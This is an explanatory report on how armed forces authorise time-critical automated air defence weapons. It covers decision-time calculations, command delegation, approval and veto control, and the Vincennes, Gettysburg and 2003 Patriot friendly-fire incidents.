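# Human control and levels of authorisation for time-critical automated weapons

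## Why some weapons act faster than people can approve, and who may authorise them

Time-critical automated weapons must finish their task within seconds or a few minutes to be useful, and they leave much of the work to machines. The best-known are air defence systems, which combine radars, computers, guns and missiles to find and shoot down aircraft, drones and other missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 armed forces operate them. Some can carry out a whole engagement while an operator only watches, so they come close to or meet the United States' definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

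Armed forces generally want a person to approve the use of force. This takes time because someone has to report the target, and someone else has to understand the report, decide and answer. Every further level of command adds delay. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) reprints an account by the analyst Benjamin Lambeth of the first six months of major combat in Afghanistan. New data links had cut the path from sensor to shooter, in some cases from hours to minutes, but the approval process was so overloaded that it lengthened the whole sequence, and some fast-moving targets got away. The same delay in responding to an incoming missile can result in the loss of a ship.

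### From detection to fire

*Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020), an account of American warships, divides air defence into three parts: detect, control and engage. A finer division has six steps, in which the defender detects an object, tracks it, identifies it, decides whether to fire, launches, and assesses the result.

Once someone has switched them on, sensors detect objects without further permission. Tracking is done mostly by software, which works out which of a radar's separate measurements belong to the same object. The result, called a track, contains the object's position and velocity and whatever the system has established about its type and identity. Tracking can fail when objects fly close together or manoeuvre unpredictably. It can also fail when ships pool their data, because ships of different generations follow different rules for numbering and labelling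 tracks.

Identification is harder. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems send a radio signal to which a friendly aircraft returns a coded answer. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing answer is much weaker evidence, because the aircraft may be an enemy, a civilian without the military code, or a friend with a faulty set, and many small drones carry no such equipment. Crews therefore also consider where the object came from, what signals it emits, and whether it keeps to an agreed route. Software can also help identify objects. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for joint air defence, lists the Navy's Aegis ships and the Army's Patriot missile batteries among the systems with an automatic identification function. According to the manual, this function can save work and time in a crowded sky, but it can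 also lead to friendly fire (a mistaken attack on one's own side), the shooting of civilians, or an enemy being mistaken for a friend.

At the decision stage, the computer compares the track with rules that people wrote beforehand, which naval engineers call "doctrine". *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) describes these rules in the Ship Self-Defense System, which the US Navy built for ships without Aegis. Operators enter separate rules for semi-automatic and automatic engagement. In the semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a shot and an operator orders it. In the automatic mode, the system fires when a track satisfies the rule. In both modes, the computer then schedules the launch, prepares the missile and ignites the motor. The ship guides some missiles in flight, but others home on the target by themselves, and people can stop those engagements only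 before launch. The last step is to assess whether a second shot is necessary.

A defender who waits gains something. As the target comes closer the sensors collect more measurements, and the identification becomes more certain. The price is lost shots. Bath gives a simplified formula for the chance of destroying every missile in a raid:

P = [1 − (1 − p)^L]^N

Here p is the chance that one shot kills its target, L is the number of successive layers of defence that get a shot, and N is the number of attackers. With five attackers and a 70 per cent chance per shot, one layer destroys the whole raid about 17 per cent of the time, two layers about 62 per cent, and three about 87 per cent. The formula assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently, which is only approximately true of real defences. Even so, it shows that if a slow approval uses up the time for an earlier layer, the crew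 may still fire, but with a much lower chance of destroying the whole raid.

### How many seconds a decision gets

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is quite near. The distance at which a radar can first detect it, in kilometres, is about 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. Subtract from the missile's flying time everything the machinery needs, and the remainder is the time for people:

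decision time = (R − d)/v − d/u − s

R is the detection distance, d is the distance from the ship at which the interception must happen, v is the speed of the attacking missile, u is the average speed of the interceptor, and s is the time for detection and tracking.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and describe no particular ship. If the ship's antenna is 16 metres above the sea and the incoming missile flies at 4 metres, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√16 + √4), or 24.7 kilometres. Suppose detection and tracking take 10 seconds and the interceptor, averaging 900 metres per second, meets the missile 8 kilometres from the ship after a flight of about 9 seconds. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, takes about 56 seconds to travel from the horizon to the point of interception, which leaves 37 seconds for a human decision. A missile flying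 at 900 metres per second covers the same distance in under 19 seconds, all of which is needed for detection, tracking and the interceptor's flight. If each approval takes 15 seconds, the crew can consult two levels of command about the slower missile but has no time to consult anyone about the faster one.

Other assumptions change the result but not its general character. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 survey, Ousborne illustrated radar performance over the sea with an antenna at 100 feet and a missile at 12 feet. Those heights extend the horizon to about 31 kilometres. A commander could also accept an interception closer to the ship, or rely on a sensor elsewhere, such as on an aircraft, to detect the missile before it crosses the ship's own horizon.

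| Illustrative case | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example, detection at 24.7 km | 37 s: two approvals | 0 s: none |
| Ousborne's heights, detection at 30.6 km | 57 s: three approvals | 6 s: none |
| Interception at 4 km instead of 8 km | 55 s: three approvals | 9 s: none |
| Distant sensor, detection at 50 km | 121 s: eight approvals | 28 s: one |

Against the fast missile, only the distant sensor leaves enough time for human approval. Even if computers detected and tracked the missile instantly, the basic example would leave less than 10 seconds, which is too short for one approval. Intercepting the missile closer to the ship leaves less room for a second shot and exposes the ship to debris.

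RANE's *The Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile Threat* (2008) describes a Russian missile, known in the West as the Sizzler, that flies its final stage at three times the speed of sound, some 20 feet above the water, and covers the last 10 miles in just over 20 seconds. The textbook case in Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* assumes detection much further out, at 56 kilometres, and allows 10 seconds between detection and launch. An attacker at the speed of sound travels 3.4 kilometres in that time, and an interceptor of equal speed meets it 26 kilometres from the defender. At three times the speed of sound, the attacker travels 10.3 kilometres before launch, and by the same arithmetic the same interceptor meets it about 11 kilometres from the defender.

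The formula gives an upper limit on the time available, and crews can lose some of that time through mistakes. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. According to the naval-history site Station HYPO, the first missile was launched 22.5 nautical miles away, with about two minutes to fly. A lookout saw the launch but took it for a distant object on the surface. A minute later the ship was hailing the pilot by radio, and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on watch, gave permission to arm the decoy launchers and put the Phalanx, the ship's last-ditch gun, on standby. The lookout then reported an incoming missile, but nobody told the officer, and the missile struck seconds later. The Stark had more time than the table's slow case for detection at the ship's own horizon. Its crew lost that time because the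 lookout misidentified the launch, the later report didn't reach the officer, and the permissions lagged behind the attack. Whitely concluded that a ship needs an instant response even in peacetime, which favours automation, but the attack supports better training and reporting at least as strongly.

### Who may authorise fire

Before any target appears, a crew already has standing instructions on what it may do. Rules of engagement are orders stating when and against whom a force may fire. They pass down political and legal limits from national leaders, and commanders at each level may add their own limits if these comply with the rules above them. Weapons control status is a narrower order that sets how certain air defence units must be of a target before firing. Under "weapons hold" a unit fires only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight" it fires only at targets it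 has identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything it has not identified as friendly. The difference between the last two matters most for unknown aircraft, because one that fails to answer the IFF question is a permitted target under "free" but not yet under "tight".

Engagement authority is the right, held by a named level of command, to order or permit fire. In the American system it starts with the joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, and normally passes to an area air defence commander. From there it may pass to regional and sector commanders, to a battalion's fire direction centre, and to the single unit that operates the launcher. Commanders delegate this authority, or pass it down, because asking all five levels above the launcher, at 15 seconds each, would take 75 seconds, about twice the time available against the slow missile in the basic example.

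How far down commanders delegate the authority to fire depends on the target. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the lowest short-range units may engage cruise missiles and drones, missile batteries may engage ballistic missiles, and the decision on enemy aircraft normally stays with the sector commander or higher. (A newer edition of their manual appeared in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.) The time available explains part of this division, and the harm a mistake could do explains the rest, since an aircraft may be carrying friendly forces or airline passengers and a ballistic missile carries no one. The scheme's weakness is that it depends on correct identification, because a crew that mistakes an aircraft for a missile will also believe it has the authority to fire.

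The Joint Chiefs of Staff also separate the authority to commit from the authority to engage. A commander with only the authority to commit can order a battery to track a target, or a fighter to intercept it, but cannot order them to shoot. This saves seconds because the battery or fighter can prepare while the request to shoot goes up the chain of command. A senior commander can delegate the authority to commit but keep the authority to engage, to keep junior officers from widening a war by accident.

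Their manual distinguishes three ways in which a higher headquarters controls its missile units:

- Under centralised control the unit must request permission for each track. This is the normal arrangement for aircraft, and it lowers the risk of hitting friends.
- Under decentralised control the headquarters watches and steps in only by exception, for instance to protect a friendly aircraft or to stop two units from firing at the same target.
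- In autonomous operations the unit has lost all contact with its headquarters, and its commander decides alone under the existing rules of engagement, weapons control status and earlier orders. "Autonomous" here describes a unit cut off from its superiors. A human crew may still be making every decision.

Delegation lets someone closer to the weapon make the decision, while pre-authorisation gives permission before a target appears, usually with conditions on the type of target, the area and the time. The right of self-defence works as a permanent pre-authorisation for American unit commanders, who always have the right and the duty to respond to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Other permissions are more specific. For example, higher authority may authorise a joint force commander in advance to cross a national border once hostilities have begun or certain conditions are met.

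A weapon under approval control fires only if a person consents to that engagement, while one under veto control fires unless a person stops it in time. Scholars have proposed finer scales, but this is the main division. It does not depend on which rank holds authority. A crew with full engagement authority may still have to press a button for every shot, and a distant headquarters may hold a veto over a battery whose own crew fires by hand.

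With Ousborne's heights and the fast missile, the operator has about 6 seconds to decide under either approval or veto control. A commander choosing between the two is choosing which error to risk if the operator is distracted or unsure: letting the missile through under approval control, or letting the weapon fire, possibly at an airliner, under veto control.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also weakens the veto. An operator who has watched a system label a thousand tracks correctly has little reason to doubt the next label, and only a few seconds to check it. Operators can also distrust a system too much, as Puscas (2022) notes in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and an operator who does may stop a shot that would have saved the ship.

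### Control when no time is left

If nobody can decide at the moment of firing, people can still decide in advance when and where to switch on the automatic mode, for how long, and against which targets. Ousborne recommended in 1993 that operators tailor the weapon to the threat with rules set beforehand "rather than attempt to react to the threat in real time".

Whitely illustrates the method with a fictional night action that lasts less than five minutes. Three amphibious ships are in a gulf, close to a hostile coast and near a busy commercial air route. Earlier that evening, the tactical action officers entered the self-defence rules, based on the group commander's instructions and their own knowledge of the threat. An aircraft leaves the civilian traffic, and the system changes its label from "assumed friendly" to "assumed hostile", then to "positive hostile" when missiles separate from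 it. The officers evaluate the targets, engage first in semi-automatic mode, and switch to full automatic for the last kills. One ship is not part of the data network, but it survives because its own system automatically destroys a missile that got through.

The story comes from engineers who helped to build the system, and everything in it works as intended. The labels are correct, and the aircraft that leaves the airliners' route is an attacker. However, a pilot with a failing engine might leave the same route. In Whitely's story the separating missiles show that the aircraft is attacking, but a rule that allowed fire one step earlier would have treated both pilots as attackers. The officers who write such a rule in the evening have to foresee that case, because nobody may have time to notice it at night.

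Strict rules of engagement can leave less time for human approval. In the same story, the rules are highly restrictive to avoid starting a fight, and Whitely notes that they shrink the space in which the ships can defend themselves. A crew that must wait for clear proof of hostility fires later, when the target is closer and only the automatic mode is quick enough. Restrictive rules may therefore leave more of the final decision to the machine.

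People disagree about whether earlier choices amount to human control. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), an infographic from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, compares military decision-making to an iceberg, with most of the critical decisions below the waterline, made well before anyone deploys a weapon. Strategic commanders turn political aims into military objectives, operational commanders turn these into tasks, and tactical commanders direct the forces. Puscas lists three practical kinds of control that many participants in the international debate now agree on: limits on the weapon itself, such as the types of target it may attack, limits on where and in what circumstances it is used, and interaction between operator and machine while it runs. Bode and Watts accept all three but regard the last as decisive. They argue that automation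 has already moved air defence operators from active control to passive supervision, a role they call minimal but "impossibly complex", and that limits set in advance do not make up for that loss.

Their criticism is strongest where an operator could have had more time. This is often the case with slower targets, especially aircraft, and an armed force that leaves the automatic mode on against them gives up a judgement it could have kept. Against the fast missile in the basic example, an operator cannot make a considered judgement, however good the screen design or training. The real alternatives are to rely on earlier choices or to leave the ship undefended.

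Control in advance depends on two safeguards. The first is a clear allocation of command levels, which settles who may switch on each automatic function, against which targets, and who may switch it off. The second is testing, because the people who set the rules cannot correct the weapon while it fires and must learn beforehand how it behaves. The most demanding form is operational testing, which uses ordinary crews under realistic conditions, unlike laboratory or developer trials. Safety limits how realistic these trials can be. To fire at lifelike missile targets safely, the US Navy used a remotely controlled decommissioned destroyer, the USS Decatur. Such firings provide good evidence about the machinery but weaker evidence about how a tired watch crew would perform at night.

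In each accident or deployment, how well the two safeguards work depends on who could authorise what, how much time they had, what anyone had tested beforehand, and what failed.

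## Warship air defence: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Gettysburg in 2024

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, and in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea. Both ships carried Aegis, the American fleet's main air defence system, and on both the captain decided to fire. The missiles were under approval control, but requiring human approval did not prevent either mistake.

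### How Aegis divides the work

Aegis joins a radar, several computers, displays, launchers and missiles into one system. Its radar can search for targets, track them and guide missiles at the same time, and it can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The command and decision computers keep the tracks and apply the crew's rules to them, and a separate weapons control computer schedules the shots.

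These rules, which naval engineers call "doctrine", are if-then statements. An officer enters conditions, such as direction, speed, height and the lack of an IFF answer, and the action the computer should take when a track meets them. The action can range from changing a label to engaging the track. In an invented example, a rule might tell the computer to label an object hostile and assign a missile to it if the object comes from the coast, gives no IFF answer, and flies below 300 metres and faster than 250 metres per second. The captain approves such rules beforehand.

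The crew also chooses how much of the work to hand over to the computer. The Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the manuals of warship combat systems, distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic ways of pairing a threat with a weapon. Operators make the pairing in manual mode, and the computer proposes or makes it in the other two. The manuals must explain the limits of each mode so that officers can account for them when drafting their ship's rules.

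A ship's system can pair a missile with a target automatically and still be unable to launch it. Crews hold weapons at graded levels of readiness, and *Weapon Posture 1*, a training slide on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, describes one at which the firing devices are in place and the system may track and engage automatically "at command discretion". Even then, according to the slide's notes, no weapon can fire until operators take further steps. On the Vincennes these steps included an order to take the target, a "firing authorize" button and a key that the captain turned. An automatic mode can therefore save time in preparing a shot while a person still controls the final switch. It removes the human decision only if the crew has set that switch in advance to permit fire.

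The last layer of defence is Phalanx, a fast-firing gun with its own radar. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, from a Navy training manual, describes it as essentially a stand-alone weapon, with automatic and manual modes, for missiles or aircraft that have got through the outer defences. The Vincennes had two in July 1988. One was out of order, and the crew had set the other to automatic with "hold fire" on, so it could prepare to engage a target but not shoot.

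### Iran Air Flight 655

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which the Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The investigators compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded radar and computer data second by second. The tapes don't show what the captain and his two principal officers had on their displays. The released version of the report also omits the section on the ship's pre-set rules, so outsiders cannot tell which automatic functions the crew had enabled. People carried out every step towards the launch that the released version lists.

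The Vincennes, under Captain Will Rogers, had been in the region for about six weeks. Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships. The attack on the Stark had happened little more than a year earlier. American intelligence had warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used.

On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. At 06:39 Greenwich time Rogers asked his superiors for permission to fire on the boats. The staff of Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the American task force from a ship at Bahrain, asked whether the boats were leaving. The crew of the Vincennes answered that the boats were closing in, received permission at 06:41, and opened fire with the ship's guns at 06:43. The fight was still going on when the airliner took off, 27 minutes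 late.

| Time | What the ship's computers recorded (nautical miles, feet) | What people reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft detected at 47 miles, sending a civilian-type IFF code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, climbing | The crew has airline schedules at hand and an operator consults one |
| 06:49 | About 40 miles, 4,000 feet | First warning, on the military distress frequency |
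| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same civilian-type code | An operator reports a military code and a "possible F-14" |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells Less it will fire at 20 miles, and he concurs |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire, and warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Operators report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | Launch at 10 miles and 12,950 feet, impact at 8 miles and 13,500 feet | Several operators recall a height of 7,000 to 8,000 feet |

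All 290 people on board died. The sequence lasted seven minutes and eight seconds, and the aircraft climbed steadily inside its assigned airway throughout.

The F-14 report arose from a badly designed control and an operator's slip. The identification supervisor's IFF display interrogated aircraft at a range he set by hand, which did not follow the track selected on the screen. He left the range set near the Bandar Abbas airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, and a military aircraft on the ground probably replied with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The main computers never attached this code to the airliner, and a colleague who repeated the interrogation got only the civilian-type reply. Another operator nevertheless typed "F-14" beside the airliner's symbol on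 the large screen that the captain watched.

The officer who advised Rogers on the air threat also passed this label up the chain of command, by radio to Less's headquarters. At 06:50 he reported an inbound F-14 that had ignored a warning. A minute later, with the aircraft 28 miles away, he said that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless it turned back, and asked whether Less agreed. Less agreed and told the ship to warn the aircraft first, which it was already doing. His headquarters had no usable live data link to check the report against. The airline schedules were in its operations office, not on the plot that he and his staff were using.

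Two levels of command had considered the engagement, but both relied on one operator's reading. A second approval reduces error only to the extent that the second person knows something the first does not. Suppose, as an illustration, that each commander has an even chance of catching a false identification. If they judge separate evidence, a quarter of such errors will get through. If the second sees only the first one's conclusion, the share stays close to half. Less's staff had been more useful about the gunboats ten minutes earlier, when they asked a factual question that the ship could answer by looking again.

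Rogers tried to check the label. His air adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles, but Rogers waited because the ship had picked up no signals from a fighter's radar. He had the missile-guidance radar pointed at the aircraft, which a fighter pilot would notice and might answer by turning away. Airliners normally carry no equipment to detect this, so he could learn little from the lack of a reaction. An officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement.

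The radio warnings were also weak evidence. An airliner couldn't be expected to hear those on the military frequency, and Fogarty judged that the pilots were probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency either, because they were busy with the climb and with two air traffic controllers. The warnings did not make clear which aircraft they meant, but they gave the right altitudes, first 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. The ship was broadcasting figures that showed a climbing aircraft shortly before its own operators began to report a descent.

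Those reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who called out updates whenever there was a gap on the crowded internal circuit. His console showed the aircraft climbing, and Fogarty thought the coordinator may have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. The air adviser repeated the reports to Rogers without looking at the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. One supervisor later had a clear but mistaken memory of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the wreck fell.

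The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much this mattered. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that either the altitude or the F-14 label had been decisive. Without the label, the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile", and Crowe thought Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

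Crowe's argument defends the captain but suggests that the procedure was at fault. If correct data would have changed nothing, the aircraft had been in danger since 06:47, when an operator gave it a default label that would change only if it answered or turned away. The crew's recent experience supported the default. American ships had issued 150 challenges in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. But these figures don't show how many airliners were in the area, because ships challenge the aircraft they already suspect. Over 1,700 commercial flights passed through the neighbouring Omani control centre in a single week, and Fogarty found that ships had too little current information to tell them apart.

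About 18 miles away, the crew of the American frigate USS Sides assessed the aircraft correctly with less capable equipment than the Vincennes had. Two operators took it for a pilgrim flight. The captain judged that it was no threat because it would pass clear of his ship, emitted no fighter radar and, even if it was an F-14, had little ability to attack ships. The Sides had just come under Rogers's tactical command, but the released timeline contains no message passing this judgement to the Vincennes. The Sides's crew had an easier task, since the aircraft wasn't heading for them and they were not in a gun battle.

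False details continued to reach senior officials after the missiles struck. The ship's written report repeated the claims that the aircraft was transmitting a military code, was descending and was at 7,800 feet. President Reagan's first statement (Reagan Library, 1988) called the shooting "a proper defensive action". Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared these claims with Fogarty's findings. Fogarty recommended no discipline. Crist issued one letter of censure, to the air adviser, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

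### Research on decisions under stress

Fogarty asked the Navy to study stress in the crews of complex warships, and Crist wanted battle simulations to measure it. In 1990 the Office of Naval Research began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. Its researchers put naval officers in simulated combat information centres and presented them with ambiguous aircraft and ships near a coast, with too much happening at once. They tried better displays and better team training as remedies.

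In *Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness* (1996), Jeffrey Morrison, Richard Kelly and Susan Hutchins tested a prototype display that showed a contact's recent movements and the evidence for and against treating it as a threat. Eight experienced command teams worked through peacekeeping scenarios using their usual equipment, with or without the prototype. With it, the teams spent less time asking one another to clarify the situation, recognised more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. Such a display addresses the altitude error directly, since the large screens on the Vincennes couldn't show altitude. But eight teams are a small sample, and taking more defensive actions doesn't show that crews would shoot down fewer airliners.

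The training work dealt with how people pass information. In *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught teams to recognise rising stress and change how they worked together, for example by offering what a colleague would need before being asked. The trained teams performed better than they had before training and better than a control group. Simulators can reproduce noise, haste and ambiguity, but not the belief that a missile is about to hit the ship.

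Stress may also be too narrow an explanation. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a 1992 thesis available through The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988*, used Fogarty's evidence to examine organisational causes instead. According to that evidence, Rogers had moved the direction of air defence to the officer beside him, who was also running the radio link to headquarters. This left the ship's own air warfare coordinator, who had not completed his formal qualification, working largely as a console operator. The arrangement removed a check between the operators and the captain, and would have done so even without stress.

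### The Gettysburg in the Red Sea

Thirty-six years later, the Gettysburg was running air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. American Homefront Project (2025) reported that it carried the latest version of Aegis. The group was fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships with drones and missiles. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out, including most of its decisions about individuals.

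In the weeks before the shooting, the Gettysburg's IFF equipment failed repeatedly, as did Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The group had done little about the IFF faults. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and it had no part in planning the first strikes on Yemen. One of the group's officials complained that their joint exercises had been a list to get through, with no time to repeat anything that didn't work.

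The carrier launched those strikes at about 17:00 Greenwich time on 21 December 2024. The air wing's defence plan for the night had not reached every unit, and the officer responsible for air and missile defence had not fully approved it. Link 16 was down from around 18:00 until just after 21:00. The Houthis struck back sooner than the Americans had expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. The group's ships then spent several hours defending themselves, according to Fine Day Radio's *Takeaways from the Navy’s investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign*.

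As the jets came back, a new watch took over in the Gettysburg's combat information centre. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new watch didn't know the IFF system was malfunctioning. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing its missiles. A radar aircraft that might have filled the gap was also having problems. The crew thought that all friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier. When two F/A-18s returning to land appeared as unknown contacts, the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

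Between 23:25 and 23:26 the Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two jets. The crew of the first jet assumed that the missile was meant for a drone until it changed course towards them, and they ejected before it hit. The second jet's crew saw the explosion, then a second missile turning towards them. The pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

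Commanders on the carrier could have intervened. In the US Navy, a subordinate often acts unless a superior objects. This arrangement, called command by negation, is veto control between people. At 23:25 the group's legal officer noticed signs that a track others had identified as a cruise missile was a friendly aircraft. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who supervised operations for the group's staff, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The investigators found that crew members on the cruiser had also ignored or not heard calls to stop.

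The ship had a safeguard that should have prevented this. Modern military IFF uses a coded exchange called Mode 5. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an opinion piece on Station HYPO, explains that the Gettysburg's missile system sends this challenge automatically before a shot and blocks the shot if the target answers correctly. The block works only if the reply arrives and the computers attach it to the right track. The investigators listed failures to display Mode 5 replies, outdated IFF information, and failures to match replies with the tracks that ships shared. The system can still fire when a reply is missing, so these faults made the safeguard unreliable on a night when the crew needed it.

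The investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", given everything he could have known, but added that action at several levels could have prevented it. In their view, he had lost track of the situation and his team could not help him regain his grasp of it. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* adds that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the shot at the second jet. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk from faulty equipment and an unpractised group. The Navy removed Hodges in January 2025. A senior official said other measures had followed. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that these could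 range from the loss of a watch qualification to proceedings under military law.

### What failed, and whether the crews could have waited

The two crews made nearly opposite mistakes in using their automated systems. The Vincennes's main computers had the correct altitude and IFF code, but the crew relied on a stray signal and a misreading instead. On the Gettysburg, the equipment gave an incomplete picture and the crew relied on it too readily, as Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports. A general instruction to trust the machine would have helped in 1988 but done harm in 2024. The Gettysburg's crew lacked a current account of which instruments were working, and the outgoing watch could have given them one in a sentence.

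Both crews had official certificates of readiness. The Vincennes held the highest ratings when it left for the Gulf, although it left early and so missed two regional exercises. Its crew had fired two practice missiles successfully, rehearsed the rules of engagement three times, and picked out mock attackers among ordinary air traffic in the Philippines. None of this closely resembled an airliner approaching during a gun battle. Fogarty proposed that some of the drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners, with the proper codes, close to simulated enemies. Exercises in which every target is hostile reward the crew that shoots first, but with these drones a crew could fail by shooting at the wrong target.

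The usual defence of both captains is that a crew under attack cannot wait for certainty. Crowe made the fullest version of this argument, saying that officers in combat must act on the weight of the evidence and rely on what their teams tell them. The threat was real in both places. An Aegis cruiser was in the Gulf mainly because of Iran's Silkworm missiles, whose flight would last seconds, and the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. A ship that holds fire too often will eventually lose people, and a subsonic sea-skimming missile leaves its crew perhaps half a minute to a minute to decide.

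On the Vincennes, however, the suspected attacker was an aircraft, and Rogers knew of it for about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. Much of his attention was on the gunboats, and Crist put his real decision time at under a minute. Lack of time is a strong defence for Rogers, but a much weaker one for his air adviser, who did not look at the altitude on his own console in the last minute and 40 seconds. At 380 knots the airliner covered about one nautical mile in ten seconds, so during a ten-second check it would have covered one of the ten miles that remained. A climbing F-14 could still attack, as Crowe would answer, but a steady climb, a civilian-type code and the absence of fighter radar would together have made a much better case for waiting than any of them alone.

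Time pressure excuses only the final moments of the Gettysburg incident. Once the crew believed that a cruise missile was coming, it had little time to reconsider, and the reduced radar coverage had probably shortened that time further. The carrier's five minutes of silence are less damning than they look, because the Gettysburg fired its second missile within about a minute of the first, and an order to spare the second jet had to come almost at once. The investigators nevertheless concluded that people across the group had the information and the time to prevent the incident. Most of that time came before 23:25. Commanders had weeks to deal with the IFF faults and hours to circulate the defence plan, confirm which jets were still in the air and brief the new watch.

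They could also have kept the authority to fire on unknown contacts at a higher level, or required a second source of identification, while the IFF equipment was unreliable. A real missile might have got through during the extra check, but a commander reviewing the fault reports in the afternoon is able to weigh that risk in a way that a watch officer at 23:25 is not. Officials later told The War Zone that the IFF software problem affected Aegis ships generally, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting faults in the system.

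## The Patriot missile system in Iraq in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. The batteries also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage. The captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg had decided to fire, but Patriot had an automatic mode that required no such decision. The battery that killed the American pilot was probably using this mode.

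### How Patriot classifies a track

Patriot entered service in the early 1980s as a defence against aircraft, and from 1988 the US Army adapted it to hit short-range ballistic missiles as well. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where a small crew watches radar tracks on screens.

The computer classifies each track by comparing it with stored criteria. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry into one of the shootings, lists the object's flight profile and the lack of an IFF response among these criteria. The two labels that mattered in 2003 were anti-radiation missile and tactical ballistic missile. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar transmissions, so it threatens the battery itself. A tactical ballistic missile falls in an arc, so the computer can predict where it will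 land. Crews also use this prediction to decide when not to fire. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that they did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were heading.

The label also determined what a crew was allowed to do. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. Its task was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. An allied aircraft was therefore in much greater danger if the computer classified it as a missile than as an aircraft of unknown nationality.

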